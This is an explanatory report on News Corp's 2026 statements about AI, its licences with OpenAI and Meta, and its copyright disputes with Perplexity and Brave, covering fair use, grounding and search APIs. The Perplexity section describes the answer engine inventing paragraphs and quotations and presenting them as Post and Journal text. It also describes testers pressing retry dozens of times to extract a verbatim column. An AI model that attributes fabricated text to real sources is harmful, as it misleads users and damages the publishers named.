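# News Corp's August 2026 warning about "AI slop", and its lawsuits and licences with AI companies

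## What Robert Thomson said on 5 August 2026

News Corp, a media company based in New York, owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times of London and the book publisher HarperCollins. Since 2024 it has sold some artificial intelligence (AI) companies the right to use its articles and sued others for using them without paying. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, calls this policy "woo and sue". On 5 August 2026, when the company published its annual results, Thomson wrote that people who use AI "would be drowning in a slimy sea of AI slop" without News Corp's journalists, authors and data. Slop is slang for poor text, pictures or video made in bulk with AI and hardly checked. Thomson also promised more licences and warned customers of companies that copy News Corp's articles that they were holding stolen goods.

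### The statement and the call

Thomson made these points twice that day. News Corp (2026) put his statement near the top of its earnings release, and about half an hour later he spoke to investors on a conference call. VectorShift, a software vendor, has posted a transcript of the call that includes the questions and answers. Its version of Thomson's opening remarks agrees with the one in AllMind's *Q4 2026 News Corp Earnings Call* on everything to do with AI.

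Thomson wrote that artificial intelligence is only as useful and as trustworthy as what goes into it, and that this makes News Corp "an absolutely critical participant in the emerging AI ecosystem". His sentence about slop comes next. Some press accounts broadened it. TheWrap's *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’* gives the impression that he was speaking up for professional journalism and creative work in general. His sentence is narrower and more commercial. It puts "our" before every item on a list that includes data and brands as well as journalists. Even if a model with bad sources gives bad answers, News Corp might not be critical to AI, because an AI company might find good sources at other publishers, or in government records and scientific journals.

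Thomson said News Corp had "trusted content relationships" with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook. It was in "advanced discussions" with several other AI companies, which he did not name. He promised aggressive action against those who "pilfer and profit from our work", and said their customers "should know they are patently in possession of stolen goods".

Thomson did not name any company he regarded as a thief in the written statement, but on the call he named Perplexity and Brave. News Corp was already suing Perplexity, whose product searches the web and writes answers to users' questions. Thomson described Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, as "brave in name only". He said it had used masked crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically, here without showing who runs them) to take in News Corp's articles, then repackaged the text and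 delivered nearly word-for-word copies to business customers. No trial will test that account, because the two companies dismissed all their claims and counterclaims with prejudice, meaning that neither can bring the same claims again. Katz (2026) reported the dismissal four months later in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*. The companies did not disclose the terms.

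When Thomson read the slop sentence aloud, he added "a cauldron of content crap", and he called the other companies in talks with News Corp "honorable". The change in his warning to customers matters more. In the prepared remarks, he said that some of the world's better-known companies were buying from the "crass kleptomaniacs" and should know better. Later, answering an analyst, he said that News Corp was focusing on clients who "knowingly or unknowingly" had bought stolen goods. That includes customers who had no idea, who are much harder to pursue than those who ought to have known. "Stolen goods" is also a metaphor, since copying an article doesn't remove the original, and copyright law has its own rules on who is liable for someone else's copying. Thomson named no customer and announced no new suit. The warning may still be useful to News Corp, because customers who have heard it will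 find it harder to plead ignorance later.

JPMorgan analyst David Karnovsky said that publishers were questioning their AI licences because of changes in their web traffic, and asked what Thomson had seen that gave him confidence. Thomson gave no figures, citing confidentiality, but said that significant deals of two types were in the pipeline: broad agreements with large AI companies, and narrower ones with firms building an AI product for a single industry. He called the existing arrangements partnerships, saying, "We are creators. They are savvy distributors."

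Entcho Raykovski of Evans and Partners asked how profitable the licences were and whether Meta's money was already in the accounts. Thomson confirmed that the Meta deal was now part of the business but again declined to go into detail. He said there were more deals to come, "and hopefully not too much litigation", since OpenAI and Meta had set benchmarks that other principled companies should follow. He had sounded keener on litigation in his opening remarks, when he said News Corp would probably soon receive its share of a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and authors and publishers whose books it had copied. He added that he expected "compelling cash-rich legal sequels".

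### An audience of investors

Companies listed on the American stock market report their results every three months, and most then hold an earnings call, on which analysts from banks and research firms, who advise investors, question management. News Corp let journalists listen but not speak, so no reporter could ask Thomson which well-known companies he had in mind.

Much of the call was about the share price. Lavanya Chandrashekar, the chief financial officer, said that News Corp's stock was "materially undervalued" and pointed to the $643 million that the company had spent buying back its own shares during the year. The remark about slop also supports the case for a higher share price, because if AI companies cannot produce a decent answer without News Corp, they will have to pay it, and its shares should be worth more. The claim could still be true, but News Corp has a financial interest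 in making it.

Thomson's promise that "there are more deals to come" is a forecast. American securities law gives companies some protection when a forecast turns out wrong, if they mark it as a forecast and attach a warning. Before Thomson began, Michael Florin, the head of investor relations, warned that actual results could differ materially from what the speakers said.

### The business behind the words

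The present News Corp dates from 2013, when Rupert Murdoch's older company of the same name separated its newspapers and books from its film and television business. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June 2026, its revenue rose 7% to $9.03 billion. Its main measure of profit, Total Segment EBITDA, rose 15% to $1.63 billion. This is its divisions' combined earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of buildings, equipment, software and acquisitions over several years. News Corp's release gives both figures by division, and the last column of the table shows EBITDA divided by revenue.

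| Division | Main businesses | Revenue ($ million) | Segment EBITDA ($ million) | EBITDA as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, data for businesses | 2,497 | 663 | 27 |
| Digital Real Estate Services | REA Group (Australia), Realtor.com (US) | 2,016 | 741 | 37 |
| Book Publishing | HarperCollins | 2,288 | 287 | 13 |
| News Media | The Times, The Sun, New York Post, Australian newspapers | 2,227 | 139 | 6 |
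| Other | Mostly central costs | 0 | −203 | n/a |
| Total | | 9,028 | 1,627 | 18 |

News Media brings in a quarter of News Corp's revenue and very little of its profit. Websites that list houses for sale made more than five times as much profit on less revenue. News Media's figures in the table understate what journalism earns, because they exclude The Wall Street Journal, which belongs to Dow Jones. But Chandrashekar said on the call that products for companies accounted for more than half of Dow Jones's profit over the year. These include Risk & Compliance, which helps banks and other firms check their clients against sanctions lists and had revenue of $392 million, and an energy information service with revenue of $301 million.

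Thomson spoke up for his journalists, but News Corp makes most of its money from property listings and business information. Licences to AI companies still matter to it. The company reported higher income from content licensing at both Dow Jones and News Media, though it did not give an amount or separate AI licences from the rest. News Media earned only $139 million in the year, and the articles are already written, so even a modest payment for using them would noticeably raise its earnings.

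A story by the Australian news agency AAP, published by Michael West Media as *‘Kleptomaniacs’* (2026), wrongly gives $423 million as the company's EBITDA for the whole year. That was the figure for the last three months, and the year's total was nearly four times as large. The story also quotes Thomson as describing Brave's material as "legally gormlessly sourced". Both transcripts have "illegally", so the misquotation removes his accusation.

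### A year of wooing and suing

Thomson had been using the slogan for at least a year. On the call of 5 August 2025, according to AlphaStreet's *News Corp (NWSA) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said that News Corp would "continue to woo and to sue", and the word "continue" suggests that the policy was already in place. He told an analyst that he preferred wooing. He also said that AI companies were spending tens of billions of dollars each on data centres, chips and energy, and needed to spend "tens of millions or more" on content. Tens of millions is about a thousandth of the chip spending he cited, which is a modest opening request for something he called crucial to the companies' success.

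Thomson's main example on the August 2025 call was Donald Trump. He argued that the president's books were still selling, but that AI engines were consuming them and profiting from Trump's thoughts at the expense of future sales. News Corp's release included the line "The Art of the Deal has become The Art of the Steal." The legal argument is shaky, because copyright protects an author's wording but not the ideas expressed. The example makes more sense as lobbying, since the Trump administration had published an AI plan that July and an analyst on the call asked how it would affect News Corp's business. Thomson also warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, would be "hearing from us" if it turned out to have used OpenAI's information. He did not mention DeepSeek on the August 2026 call.

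Thomson had been more optimistic in November 2025. In the quarterly release from News Corp (2025), he said that "enlightened companies and wise courts" were coming to accept that content has to be bought. "Courtship and courts are both crucial components of our strategy," he said. He called AI without good information "empty, ignorant infrastructure" and "Chips without chops". He expected to announce more partnerships soon.

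By February 2026 investors had begun to worry that AI would damage companies like News Corp, and Thomson tried to reassure them. As evidence, News Corp (2026) cited an existing agreement with Bloomberg, the financial data company, that had been widened to cover AI rights to Dow Jones content. "Provenance is paramount", Thomson wrote, meaning that it matters where information comes from. AAP's *Crocodiles in the moat* reports that on the call he described a moat around the company's content, filled with saltwater crocodiles, sharks and lawyers. He called the strategy "woo or sue" this time, and said that AI companies could get access to News Corp's proprietary content only if they paid. That is hard to square with his speech six months later, in which he said Brave had stolen the content "at scale". His February claim is better read as describing the policy's aim than what was happening.

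News Corp announced its agreement with Meta in March. On the May 2026 call, Thomson told investors, "We are an AI inputs company" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI partnerships*), and said that several more deals were under negotiation. He also warned again about firms scraping the company's articles (copying them with crawlers, usually without permission), according to TheWrap's *News Corp. Negotiating More AI Deals as It Touts Content Value*.

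Thomson's earlier statements allow a rough check on his August 2026 promise. In August 2025 he spoke of advanced negotiations with several AI companies, without naming them. News Corp reached the wider Bloomberg agreement and the one with Meta over the following year, so the earlier statement had some basis. In August 2026 he again spoke of advanced discussions with several unnamed companies. His statements in the releases of August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 contain nothing like the August 2026 warning to customers.

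### Four things to do with an article

Thomson's verbs (pilfer, scrape, steal, fence) cover several different acts. An AI company can use a news article in at least four ways, and the lawsuits and licences depend on which use is at issue.

In an invented example, a newspaper in a port city publishes an 800-word article for its subscribers. The reporter has spent three weeks getting hold of an engineers' report, and the article reveals that the Calder Bridge will close for five months from 1 March.

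The company can train a model on the article. A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to calculate, for a given stretch of text, the probabilities of what comes next. In training, software runs the article through the model piece by piece. After the words "the Calder Bridge will close for five", the model may give "months" a probability of 0.20. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the next time "months" might get 0.25. Training reduces the sum of −log *p* over all the pieces of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Here the term for "months" falls from 1.61 to 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The software repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, of which the bridge article is a tiny part. The trained model does not store the article as a file, but models can sometimes reproduce passages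 word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the training text. A model whose training ended in January contains nothing about a bridge story from February.

The company can also index the article. A crawler copies the page, and software records which words occur in it, like the index of a book. Many modern indexes also store numbers that represent the page's meaning, so a search for "harbour crossing shut" can find the article even if it uses different words. Search engines have indexed pages since the 1990s, and publishers have mostly welcomed it because a headline with a link brings them readers. A publisher that wants to keep crawlers out can post a notice on its site or block them by name. Neither works well against a crawler that hides its name, which is why Thomson emphasised the masks.

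Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant text when a user asks a question and giving it to the model to answer from. If a user asks "When does the Calder Bridge close?", the system searches an index, fetches a newspaper article and gives the model its text along with the question. The model then answers from the article that the bridge closes on 1 March for five months. The article can be ten minutes old, so the answer can include news from after the model was trained. Users also have much less reason to visit the newspaper's site, even if the answer links to it. Products such as Perplexity's depend on grounding.

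Finally, a company that has an index can sell access to it through a search API, a paid service that takes queries from another firm's software and returns a list of results, extracts or the text of whole pages. A bank, for example, might buy access to build an assistant for its staff. The bank's software asks about the Calder Bridge, receives the passage, or all 800 words, and passes them to the bank's own model. The newspaper may never learn that the bank used its text. Thomson was attacking this business when he spoke of Brave's "data for AI products", and he was warning customers like this bank.

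A company that wants to do any of this with the publisher's consent needs a licence, a contract that lets it use the content on stated terms for payment. A licence can allow some uses and exclude others. For example, the newspaper might let an AI company ground answers in its articles for three years, with a link each time, but forbid it to train on them or pass the text on. A report that says only that a publisher "has a deal" therefore leaves out most of the important details.

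In the United States, a company without a licence will usually argue that it didn't need one because its copying was fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act permits some copying without permission, and judges weigh four factors in each case. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or only substitutes for it. The second is the nature of the work. A news report gets weaker protection than a novel, and the facts in it get none, so anybody may report that the bridge closes on 1 March. The third is the amount taken relative to the whole, so copying one sentence of the bridge article is easier to defend than copying all 800 words. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, including the market for licences. No single factor settles every case, and the company that did the copying has to show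 that its use was fair. Britain and Australia, where News Corp also publishes, have narrower exceptions.

This test can give different results for the four uses. Training copies the whole article, but for a purpose very different from that of the newspaper's readers. Indexing also copies the whole article, but shows the public only a line or two. A grounded answer may use only a fact that nobody owns, or it may follow the reporter's paragraphs so closely that nobody needs the original. Selling the full text to a bank seems closest to the newspaper's own business, and a fair use defence is probably weakest there.

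The fourth factor also explains how News Corp's licences can support its lawsuits. Each licence it signs is evidence that a market for such licences exists, and so that a company that copies without paying is harming that market. Thomson was making a commercial point when he told analysts that OpenAI and Meta had set benchmarks for others, but News Corp's lawyers could use it too. Judges treat the argument about lost licence fees with some caution because it can be circular: the publisher has lost a fee only if the law required the copier to pay one.

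## The lawsuit against Perplexity

On 21 October 2024 two News Corp companies, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings (the publisher of the New York Post), sued Perplexity AI in the federal court in Manhattan. Perplexity, based in San Francisco, calls its product an answer engine. The case tests Thomson's claim that companies that use News Corp's articles for grounding are stealing them.

The publishers had written to Perplexity in July 2024, offering to discuss a licence. In their *Complaint* (2024), Dow Jones and NYP Holdings alleged that Perplexity "did not bother to respond". Less than two months later they amended that passage to reflect an emailed reply, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases. They amended the complaint again in January 2025 without changing their claims.

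### From the question to the answer

Crawlers fill Perplexity's index before anyone asks a question, and they keep adding to it. The publishers allege that the crawlers took articles from the newspapers' own sites and from those of companies licensed to republish them. They also allege that the crawlers sometimes ignored robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to keep out. They argue that copying an article into the index infringes copyright even if no user ever sees any of it. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of articles were copied, but could not confirm the number because only Perplexity could inspect the index.

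When a user asks a question, the software copies the most relevant passages from the index into a language model's context window, the text that the model works from. The model then writes an answer with links to the sources. In a letter to the court, Perplexity AI (2025) said that it uses other companies' models for this step and doesn't rely on those models for content. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had described the principle in an interview that the publishers quote: "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve." This rule should make the model less likely to invent things, but it also makes each answer depend closely on other people's text.

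The publishers' second copyright claim is that Perplexity's answers infringe when they reproduce all or part of an article, or paraphrase or summarise it so fully that they replace it. In their clearest example, a user of Perplexity Pro, the $20-a-month version, asked what the Post's lead sports columnist had recently said about the New York Mets. The product described several pieces. The user then asked for the full text of one and received, word for word, the whole column, which the Post had printed on 23 June 2024.

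The publishers also show the free version giving a detailed summary of a subscriber-only Wall Street Journal article. That example probably matters more commercially, because summarising is Perplexity's main business and few people ask a search engine to retype an article.

### Invented text under the Post's name

On another occasion, Perplexity Pro reproduced the first 139 words of an August 2024 Post article, then added five paragraphs that the Post had never published. When a user asked for key quotations from the Journal article, the product supplied several, but only the phrase "limited inventory and production capability" appeared in the article.

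The publishers can't use copyright against the invented paragraphs, because nobody copied them. They brought a separate claim under trademark law, which protects the names customers use to identify where a product comes from. One part of the claim is false designation of origin, which means misleading people about who made or approved something. The other is dilution, which means weakening a famous name by attaching it to something else. The publishers don't have to prove that anyone was confused to show dilution. Copyright's fair use rules don't apply to either part, so the publishers could lose both copyright claims and still win this one.

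### Perplexity's search defence

Perplexity said in its formal answer to the suit that courts had long accepted "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" as fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026).

This argument is a serious one in Manhattan because the federal appeals court there, the Second Circuit, accepted a version of it in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books without permission to make them searchable, and showed users only short snippets. The court held that this was fair use. In 2018, however, the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News had challenged only the clips, not the search function, and the court agreed that the clips deprived Fox of licensing revenue.

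The publishers reply that ordinary search engines copy pages in order to send people to them, whereas Perplexity advertised that its users could "Skip the Links". The publishers had detected almost no visitors from Perplexity's citations, although it was handling about 250 million queries a month. They also cite News Corp's licence with OpenAI as evidence of a market that Perplexity is harming. Perplexity has since dropped the slogan, but the publishers can still use it as evidence of what the product was for.

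That reply is strong against answers that reproduce long passages, but weaker against the index alone. Google's search index also contains copies of whole articles, and the publishers accept that newspapers have not traditionally objected to Google's. They say Perplexity's index is different because of how it uses the copies. The claim about the index therefore probably depends on the claim about the answers, although the publishers present it as independent.

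### Facts and the words that carry them

Perplexity also argues that "neither facts nor ideas can be owned by authors". Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, as saying "You can't copyright facts." That is correct under American law. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy the names and numbers in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. Copyright protects what an author adds to the facts, including the wording and sometimes the selection and arrangement.

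In the invented Calder Bridge example, the reporter's three weeks of work therefore give the newspaper no copyright in the news of the closure. But suppose the article opens with a retired ferryman watching the traffic, turns to the engineers' findings and ends with the ferryman pricing a new boat. An answer that kept this order and these details and only lightly reworded the sentences might infringe copyright, even if no sentence matched exactly.

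The point about facts does little to defend the index, since a crawler copies a newspaper's wording along with its facts. It helps much more with summaries, and judges in the same Manhattan court have reached different results on those. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over ChatGPT's bulleted summaries of its articles, because he found them too different from the originals. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of publishers proceed with a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses. Cohere had argued that its summaries contained only facts, but she held that the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also copied their expression.

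The rulings can be reconciled because both judges compared particular summaries with particular articles. Short bullet points in a model's own style usually won't infringe copyright, but a close retelling might. In October 2025 Stein also let novelists proceed with a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books, but a novel's plot is invented, unlike the events in a news report. All three were early rulings on whether a claim could continue, and none decided whether a summary that borrows expression is fair use.

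*The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that AI summaries can be fair use because they are more than abridgements. They change the search process by letting people compare sources and ask further questions. This argument would help Perplexity on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. It may hurt the company on the fourth, the effect on the market, because a reader who can ask follow-up questions has even less reason to open the article.

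### Citations and prompts

Perplexity answers the trademark claim by arguing that merely citing a source doesn't imply any affiliation with it. That must be right for accurate citations, or newspapers could not quote one another. But it is a poor answer to the five invented paragraphs, because somebody who asks for the text of a Post article and receives paragraphs presented as that text will naturally believe that the Post published them. The publishers have difficulty showing how often this happens. They alleged a "high probability" of false attribution, but gave examples and no rate.

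Perplexity's remaining defence is that its users are responsible for any copying in the answers. It made this argument most directly against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which sued it in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes the company as saying that infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", meaning an act that would make the company itself the copier. This defence also has a precedent in a 2008 Second Circuit ruling that cable television customers who recorded programmes on machines run by their cable company were making the copies themselves.

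Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) records the two newspapers' reply that Perplexity can't blame users for what its own system produces. The comparison with cable television also has a weakness, because cable customers chose which programme to record, while Perplexity's software usually chooses which articles to retrieve. And users play no part in the crawling, so the defence can't justify copying articles into the index.

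In the Dow Jones case, Perplexity has accused the publishers of "entrapment". *Perplexity claims News Corp tried to 'entrap' chatbot to make copyright case* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the company searched its records and found hundreds of queries that it attributes to the publishers, whose complaint included only four exchanges. In one exchange left out of the complaint, the tester asked about a Journal report on drug advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, received a summary, and then asked for the first two paragraphs word for word, which the product refused to provide. Dwyer said that at one point the publishers' side had pressed "retry" more than 50 times. The publishers have declined to hand over most of their queries, arguing that these are protected preparation for a lawsuit.

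The accusation is weaker than it sounds. Perplexity's answers are private, so a newspaper can only find out what they contain by asking the product questions, and the product has still reproduced a whole column even if it took two requests. But the number of attempts does affect how much harm the publishers can prove. If the product gives out full articles only after dozens of tries, few readers are using it that way to avoid a subscription. In Perplexity's own example, the product had already summarised the Journal's article before it refused a request, and summaries seem to be the use most likely to draw readers away from the Journal.

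### The rulings so far

Perplexity first tried to have the case dismissed or moved to California. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused both requests in her August 2025 *Opinion and Order*. She found that Perplexity plainly did business in New York, where it had an office, staff and advertising. She also let the publishers keep ten works they had added after filing the suit, raising the total from 326 to 336, according to MediaPost. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed copyright or whether its use was fair.

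The later rulings concern discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The publishers have won most of these disputes. They lost one on 20 March 2026, when Failla refused to make Perplexity hand over documents on how it measures and improves its product's performance (Law360, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). Less than three weeks later, Moreno's *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* (2026) reported that Failla had ordered Perplexity to produce seven more months of user logs, rejecting its argument that this would be too burdensome. In July she gave the publishers access to two founders' personal Gmail correspondence. MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026) says that there was evidence the founders had used these accounts for company business, and that they seemed to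 have trouble remembering doing so.

The logs may be the most important evidence in the case. ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* (2026) explains that Perplexity records each user's question, how the system found and ranked material, the instructions it sent to the model, and the answer. Perplexity had already turned over more than 100 terabytes of logs and two snapshots of its index, totalling more than 300 terabytes. The publishers can use the snapshots and logs together to trace an article from the index to an answer. They can also see what ordinary users asked for, which the four exchanges in the complaint can't show.

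The logs could help Perplexity instead. In a separate case that newspapers brought against OpenAI, the company examined 20 million ChatGPT logs and counted 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A similar result here would weaken the claim that Perplexity often gives its users whole articles. However, that count would not include summaries, and the rate could be much higher for a product built to search the web than for a general chatbot.

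Failla's February 2026 schedule gave the parties until 20 July to gather evidence about the facts and until 19 October to gather evidence from experts, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026). The schedule set no date for a trial or for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The parties in the Times and Tribune cases, which are further behind, proposed to begin their summary-judgment arguments on 15 September 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NYT, Chicago Tribune, Perplexity AI submit case management plans* (2026). Failla declined to treat those cases as related to hers, so Loretta Preska, the judge hearing them, may reach a different conclusion about the same product.

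Other publishers suing Perplexity include CNN, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster in New York. Fortune (2025) reported that Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun had sued it in Japan. Reddit has also sued over the scraping of its site.

### What a win would settle

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings want a court order forbidding Perplexity to copy their articles or to answer from any index that contains them. They also want Perplexity to destroy every index that has contained their work, unless it can prove it has removed that work. They are seeking either Perplexity's profits and their own losses, or statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a court can award without proof of loss.

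The Copyright Act normally allows statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but the publishers want a separate award for every electronic copy. The maximum for 336 works would be $50.4 million, less than 2% of the $3 billion at which investors were reportedly valuing Perplexity in 2024. An order to destroy the index could hurt the company far more, especially if it had trouble separating News Corp's articles from the rest.

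The effect on the wider market depends on which claims succeed. If the publishers win only on word-for-word answers, Perplexity could install stricter filters and continue without a licence. If they also win on summaries, it would have to write shorter and more factual answers or pay for a licence. A win on the index would have the widest effect, because an answer engine would then need permission even to store an article for this purpose. Other trial judges could still disagree with the ruling, since only a Second Circuit decision would bind the federal trial courts in New York and only a Supreme Court decision would settle the matter nationally.

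Whatever the result, the lawsuit would leave largely open whether AI companies can legally train models on articles without permission. The publishers don't claim that Perplexity trained a model on their articles, and Perplexity told the court that it doesn't build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like ChatGPT run on. Judges in other cases have already disagreed about training. A finding that answers drawn from current articles take readers away from the Journal would be poor evidence that a model trained on the Journal's old articles does the same, because such a model can't supply the day's news.

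## The dispute with Brave, from first letter to dismissal

News Corp's dispute with Brave Software lasted 21 months and involved two lawsuits. It ended in December 2026, before any judge had decided whether Brave's business was lawful. Brave, a San Francisco company best known for its web browser, sells search results to companies whose products write answers from news articles. Perplexity has been one of its customers.

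### The letter of February 2025

On 27 February 2025 News Corp's lawyers wrote to Brendan Eich, Brave's founder and chief executive. Stempel (2025) reported that they accused Brave of "widescale theft of intellectual property" and of selling what it took to some of the technology companies it publicly derided. They told Brave to stop visiting News Corp's websites and to pay for everything it had used. They also asked which AI companies had received the articles, what limits Brave put on the length of its excerpts, and how to recognise its crawlers.

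The lawyers gave Brave 14 days to agree. On the thirteenth day, 12 March 2025, Brave asked the federal court in San Francisco for a declaratory judgment (Brave Software, 2025). A company can seek this kind of ruling on whether conduct is lawful before anyone sues it. Brave wanted the court to declare that it had not infringed copyright or broken the terms of service on News Corp's sites, and that News Corp was misusing its copyrights.

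Brave said it feared a claim for billions of dollars in statutory damages, so it may have preferred an early ruling to years of uncertainty. Suing first also let it choose the court. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had ruled in 2003 and 2007 that image search engines could copy pictures to show small versions of them. A judge in Manhattan, where News Corp was already suing Perplexity, had ruled in 2013 against Meltwater, which scraped Associated Press stories and sold excerpts to business clients.

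The letter dates from February 2025, and Brave attached it to the complaint it filed that March. News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) gives the same date for the letter attached to Brave's second complaint, filed in May 2026. Some 2026 reports are unclear or wrong about these dates. Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026), which covers the second suit, mentions a letter "in February" without giving the year. Tani (2026), in *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, says Brave sued in February.

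The first suit lasted three months. Brave Software and News Corp agreed to end it in their *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2025), with each paying its own costs. "Without prejudice" meant that Brave could bring the same claims again. The companies then tried to negotiate a licence. News Corp says the talks lasted nearly a year and that it believed it had a deal when Brave walked away. It has denied parts of Brave's account of that period. On 19 May 2026 Brave sued again in the same federal district, relying on the same letter.

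### An index for other companies' software

Brave's crawlers copy public web pages into its own search index, which it built partly on technology from Tailcat, a company it bought in 2021. Few search companies have their own index. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, for example, take their results from Microsoft's Bing. Brave describes itself as the only American company besides Google and Microsoft to have built search technology at scale. Its search page shows links, each with a title, a date and an excerpt of at most 300 characters. Sometimes an AI-written summary appears above them, with links to its sources.

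Since May 2023 Brave has also sold access to the index through a search API. A chatbot using the API gets the same links and titles as a person, along with structured details such as a film's director or review scores. It also gets more text than a person does. Brave Software told the court that it may give a chatbot up to five excerpts per website, including "alternate snippets for AI" that people using the search page never see.

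The extra text lets a model write an answer without opening the page. If a bank asked about the invented Calder Bridge, Brave might return a link to the newspaper's article and five passages from it, covering the date, the engineers' findings and the retired ferryman.

When News Corp sent its letter, Brave offered this service in several tiers. "Data for Search" included ordinary short excerpts. The more expensive "Data for AI" added longer "Extra-alternate Snippets" and the output of Brave's Summarizer. Prices started at $5 per thousand queries. Brave also offered customers "rights to use data for AI inference", meaning to answer questions with it, and some premium customers could store the data to train models.

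When a journalist asked about those rights in July 2023, Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, replied that Brave was selling rights to "the output of the API request" and not to anybody's content. Brave can charge for finding a relevant page, but including a reporter's sentences in the output does not change who owns the copyright in them.

### What News Corp alleged

News Corp answered the second suit on 21 July 2026, and its subsidiaries Dow Jones and NYP Holdings filed two counterclaims against Brave. One accused Brave of infringing copyright by copying articles into its index, and the other by selling text from those articles. Both concerned the search API, not Brave's public search page. The subsidiaries did not sue for breach of the websites' terms of service, although News Corp had raised that in the letter.

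They complained that Brave disguises its crawlers so that publishers cannot block them by name. News Corp said Brave had publicly admitted this. Brave had told the court in 2025 that it respects the "noindex" tag, a line of code publishers use to ask search engines to leave a page out, and that it shows results only from sites that Google also indexes. Publishers can therefore keep pages out of Brave's results, but apparently only by removing them from Google's too, and Google handles nearly 90% of searches.

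Hiding a crawler does not in itself infringe copyright, but proof of it might have helped News Corp show that the copying was wilful, which raises the maximum damages. It would probably have been less useful against a fair use defence, because the Supreme Court said in 2021 that it doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use.

The two sides also disagreed about how much text Brave sold. News Corp alleged that before March 2025 each Extra-alternate Snippet contained about 150 to 260 words, copied verbatim, and that the API returned up to five of them for each search result. Five of the longest would total 1,300 words, more than most news articles. Brave's stated limit of 300 characters is about 50 words, so five excerpts of that length would total about 250 words.

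The two companies may have been counting the same text differently. If News Corp counted a bundle of five excerpts as one snippet, its figure nearly matches Brave's. News Corp's own measurements fit that explanation. It found that the API returned about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from a Barron's article and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article. News Corp also said that in one case the API had reproduced a whole Post article with minimal changes. Brave had assured the court that its search results never contain the full text of a page. A very short article could fit into five excerpts, but if that happened, Brave's assurance was wrong.

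Brave's claim that each excerpt was on average less than 1% of the content it came from also looks doubtful for news. A 50-word excerpt is less than 1% of a page only if the page has more than 5,000 words. One excerpt of that length would be about 6% of the 800-word bridge article, and five would be about 31%.

News Corp also described the Summarizer's output as verbatim or nearly so, but supported this less well. Although it explained that the Summarizer works by grounding, its word counts are for verbatim text returned by the API, and it gave no separate measurement of the summaries. Brave called them "high-level summaries", according to Stempel (2026). If they mostly restated facts in new words, News Corp would have faced the same problem as the publishers in the Manhattan cases about summaries.

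The allegation about licences probably mattered most, because it concerned the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. News Corp argued that Brave was selling its articles to the companies that might otherwise pay News Corp for them. To show that a market existed, it cited its own agreements with OpenAI and Meta. It also cited OpenAI's agreements with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times, Meta's with Reuters, and Google's with the Associated Press.

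Brave had already argued that it was selling something different. News Corp might license articles for training models, it said, but no News Corp company could search the whole web for a chatbot when a user asked a question. Brave was right about search, but News Corp's licences cover current articles as well as its archive, and current articles are useful mainly for answering questions. An AI company could get links from Brave and pay News Corp for the text, but the more text Brave includes with the links, the less reason the company has to buy a licence. However, News Corp did not name any AI company that had turned down a licence because it could buy from Brave.

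News Corp's complaint was also mostly about Brave's past conduct. The company believed that Brave had stopped crawling its sites in about March 2025, when the first suit began. News Corp called the pause a temporary attempt to limit damages, and suspected that Brave was still collecting News Corp articles from other sites.

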